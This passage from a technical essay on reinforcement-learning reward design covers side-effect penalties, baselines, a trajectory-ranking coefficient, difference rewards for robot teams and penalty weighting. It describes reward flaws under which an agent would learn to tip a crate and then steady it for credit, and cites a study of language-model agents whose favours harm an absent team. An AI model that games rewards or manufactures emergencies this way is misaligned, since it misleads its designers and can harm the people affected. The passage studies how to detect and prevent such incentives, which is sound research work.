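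Swapping single actions also misses incentives that take several steps, such as rescuing a vase and then putting it back. For those, the designer has to compare whole courses of behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, do this with their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and the coefficient measures how well the reward's ranking agrees. If there are no ties, it is

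$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs ranked alike and $Q$ the number ranked oppositely. It runs from −1 to 1, and the full formula also handles ties.

The coefficient can show the effect of a baseline too. In the red-light example, the designer would rank stopping at the light first, staying parked second and running the light last. The totals calculated earlier for that example give:

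| Baseline | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Initial inaction | 0.33 | 1 |

The initial inaction baseline makes the car stop at both weights, but at β = 5 the penalized reward is still higher for running the light than for staying parked. If the car were unable to stop, it would make the wrong choice, and watching the trained car drive would not reveal this.

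Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, in endless tasks, some changes to a reward never alter how it ranks behaviours that start from the same distribution of states. One such change has the same form as the penalty with refunds that Griffin and colleagues proposed. Suppose a robot breaks a vase, the distance from the baseline rises from 0 to 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The robot loses 0.99 of reward at once and gets back 0.01 at every later step. The discounted refunds add up to exactly 0.99, so the penalty has no effect in an endless task and works only in tasks that end.

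The evidence for the coefficient comes from ordinary task rewards. In a study of 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, access to it gave them a 41% higher success rate at picking rewards that trained good policies. Penalties are harder to test because they are meant to cover side effects that nobody listed, and the person ranking the examples can judge only the side effects in those examples. Before using the penalty elsewhere, a designer can still run the test in many small worlds with a known objective, like the performance function that Krakovna and colleagues hid from their agents.

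### Incentive tests for teams

Researchers working on difference rewards would do well to borrow a practice from side-effects research: building a tiny world to test for one suspected bad incentive. Tests of difference rewards usually measure the whole team's performance, so a flawed reward can score well if the task never triggers the flaw.

Proofs don't remove the need for such tests. *COSAC* (2026) proves that, when agents act in turn, a reward stays factored if the subtracted term depends only on what earlier agents did. But the definition of "factored" holds later agents' actions fixed, so a reward could meet it even if the agent's choice caused a teammate to respond badly.

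A delayed-effect test needs three versions of the same job. In each, robot A can pay 1 to prepare something that earns the team 10:

1. The payoff comes in the same step.
2. The payoff comes one step later, but only if A acts again. For example, A walks to a crate and then lifts it.
3. The payoff comes one step later whatever A does. For example, A lays a ramp that robot B then uses.

The offsetting test checks whether A can gain by undoing its own work. A can sweep, which earns the team 1 per step, or tip a crate so that it will fall at the next step unless A steadies it. If the crate falls, the team loses 10. A achieves nothing by tipping the crate and then steadying it.

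The table shows how much more credit A gets for preparing than for waiting, and for tipping and steadying than for sweeping twice. There is no discounting, and A lifts or steadies the crate when the time comes. The first three numbers should be positive and the last negative.

| Reward | Payoff at once | Payoff later, if A acts | Payoff later, whatever A does | Tipping and steadying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
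| Team reward, added up over time | 9 | 9 | 9 | −2 |
| One-step difference, no-op | 9 | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| One-step difference, policy average | 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Difference in predicted returns, either baseline | 9 | 9 | 9 | −2 |
| Difference from A idling since the start | 9 | 9 | 9 | −2 |

With a one-step no-op baseline, A gets a reward of 0 for tipping the crate, because the team loses nothing yet. A then gets 10 for steadying it, because the crate would have fallen if A had done nothing. So A would learn to create emergencies and resolve them.

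This is the reverse of side-effect penalties, where the stepwise baseline prevents offsetting. The results differ because a penalty can't fall below zero. Steadying the crate would at best add no penalty, and under an absolute-value measure with rollouts it would add another 10. A difference reward is signed, so preventing a loss counts as a gain even if the agent caused the danger.

The policy average fails the second version for another reason. Under any policy, A's credits at the later step average out to zero, so walking to the crate gains nothing from the lift that follows. (The fourth row assumes an accurate critic, and that each step's credit goes only to that step's action. If the designer also added later credits to earlier actions, tipping the crate could pay again.)

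Each test needs a control agent trained on the plain team reward, just as Krakovna and colleagues included agents without a penalty. If the control agent also fails, the problem lies in the team reward or the learning method rather than the baseline.

A larger version could be run in the wildfire simulator. Moghaddasi used a learning algorithm that added the credit from later steps, so a move towards the fire was rewarded for the suppression that followed. This method, the second row of the table, should fail when an agent has to lay a firebreak well ahead of the fire and then leave. The simulator can't be used to test for manufactured emergencies, though, because the agents can't increase burning.

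### Rules for a safe default

Designers of difference rewards could also borrow the side-effects field's concern with whether the default is safe. Five rules would cover the problems that have come up:

1. **The default doesn't depend on the agent's current action.** *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* states this as a condition for any role whose contribution the designer removes.
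2. **The default exists in every situation where the agent gets credit.** The same method has no such default for its Solver.
3. **Teammates can cope with it.** *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes agents that each examine one region of a scan and a final agent that writes the report. Deleting one agent's findings gives the final agent an input unlike anything in normal use. The change in score then depends partly on how well it copes with the gap.
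4. **The default isn't a disaster.** Idling broke this rule when it meant blocking the doorway. A designer can catch this by comparing the team reward under the default with the rewards for the agent's ordinary actions.
5. **The agent can't profit by making the default worse.** The tipped crate tests for this.

Replacing a deleted message with a typical one would satisfy rule 3, but the credit would then measure the effect of the message rather than the effect of the sender's presence.

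### What does not transfer

A designer can multiply every difference reward by 100 without changing which action is best, and training methods rely on this. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization*, for example, allows raw rewards on different scales because the optimizer normalizes them before updating the models.

The size of a penalty matters because the agent weighs it against the task. In a small game from Li and Dennis, a player who chooses X earns 3 if its partner cooperates, but a hostile partner could reduce that to 0. Choosing Y earns 2 whatever the partner does. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the partner's power, X is worth $3 - 3\lambda$ and Y is worth 2, so Y becomes the better choice when $\lambda$ exceeds one third.

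Normalizing a penalty separately from the task reward would change the agent's goal. Suppose the penalty for breaking a vase is 10, and the designer divides each batch of penalties by its standard deviation. If the agent breaks a vase in half the runs, the standard deviation is 5 and the penalty becomes 2. If it breaks one in only 1% of runs, the penalty stays at about 10. The penalty for the same damage would then depend on how often the agent causes it. Normalizing the combined total is safe because it scales the task reward and the penalty together.

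Finding the right weight is hard. Lindner and colleagues point out that if a designer starts with a high weight and lowers it in fixed steps, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely. Suppose a careful method earns a reward of 5 with a deviation of 1, and a careless one earns 5.4 with a deviation of 1.1. The agent works carefully only if the weight β is between 4 and 5. A designer who tries 12, 9, 6 and 3 sees the agent do nothing at the first three weights and work carelessly at the last.

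Wolpert and Tumer noted that designers of artificial teams can choose each agent's entire "psychology", whereas anti-trust regulators have to add incentives to goals that people already have. Someone adding a side-effect penalty is closer to the regulator, because the task reward already exists and has to keep working.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian could borrow credit assignment because they avoided weighing penalties against task reward. Their robots put the task strictly first and use the penalty only to choose between equally good ways of doing it. Multiplying all the penalties by 100 wouldn't change what the robots do, so the designer can rescale penalties as freely as difference rewards. The drawback is that a robot won't do its task even slightly worse to prevent damage.

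Choudhury and colleagues let each robot sacrifice up to a fixed amount of task value, called the slack, to avoid side effects. With a slack of 2, a robot would give up 1 unit of task value to walk around a vase, but it wouldn't give up 3 to save the whole building. The method depends on their assumption that side effects are undesirable but not catastrophic.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured how a weighted penalty affects both harm and helpfulness when language-model agents do each other favours that can harm an absent team. In situations designed as traps, penalizing harmful favours cut the share that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But agents granted favours less often, down from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting agents' success rate fell by the same amount. The paper also tested using the counterfactual as information instead of as a penalty, with an automatic check that showed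 agents which code had broken later tests. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to carry them out.
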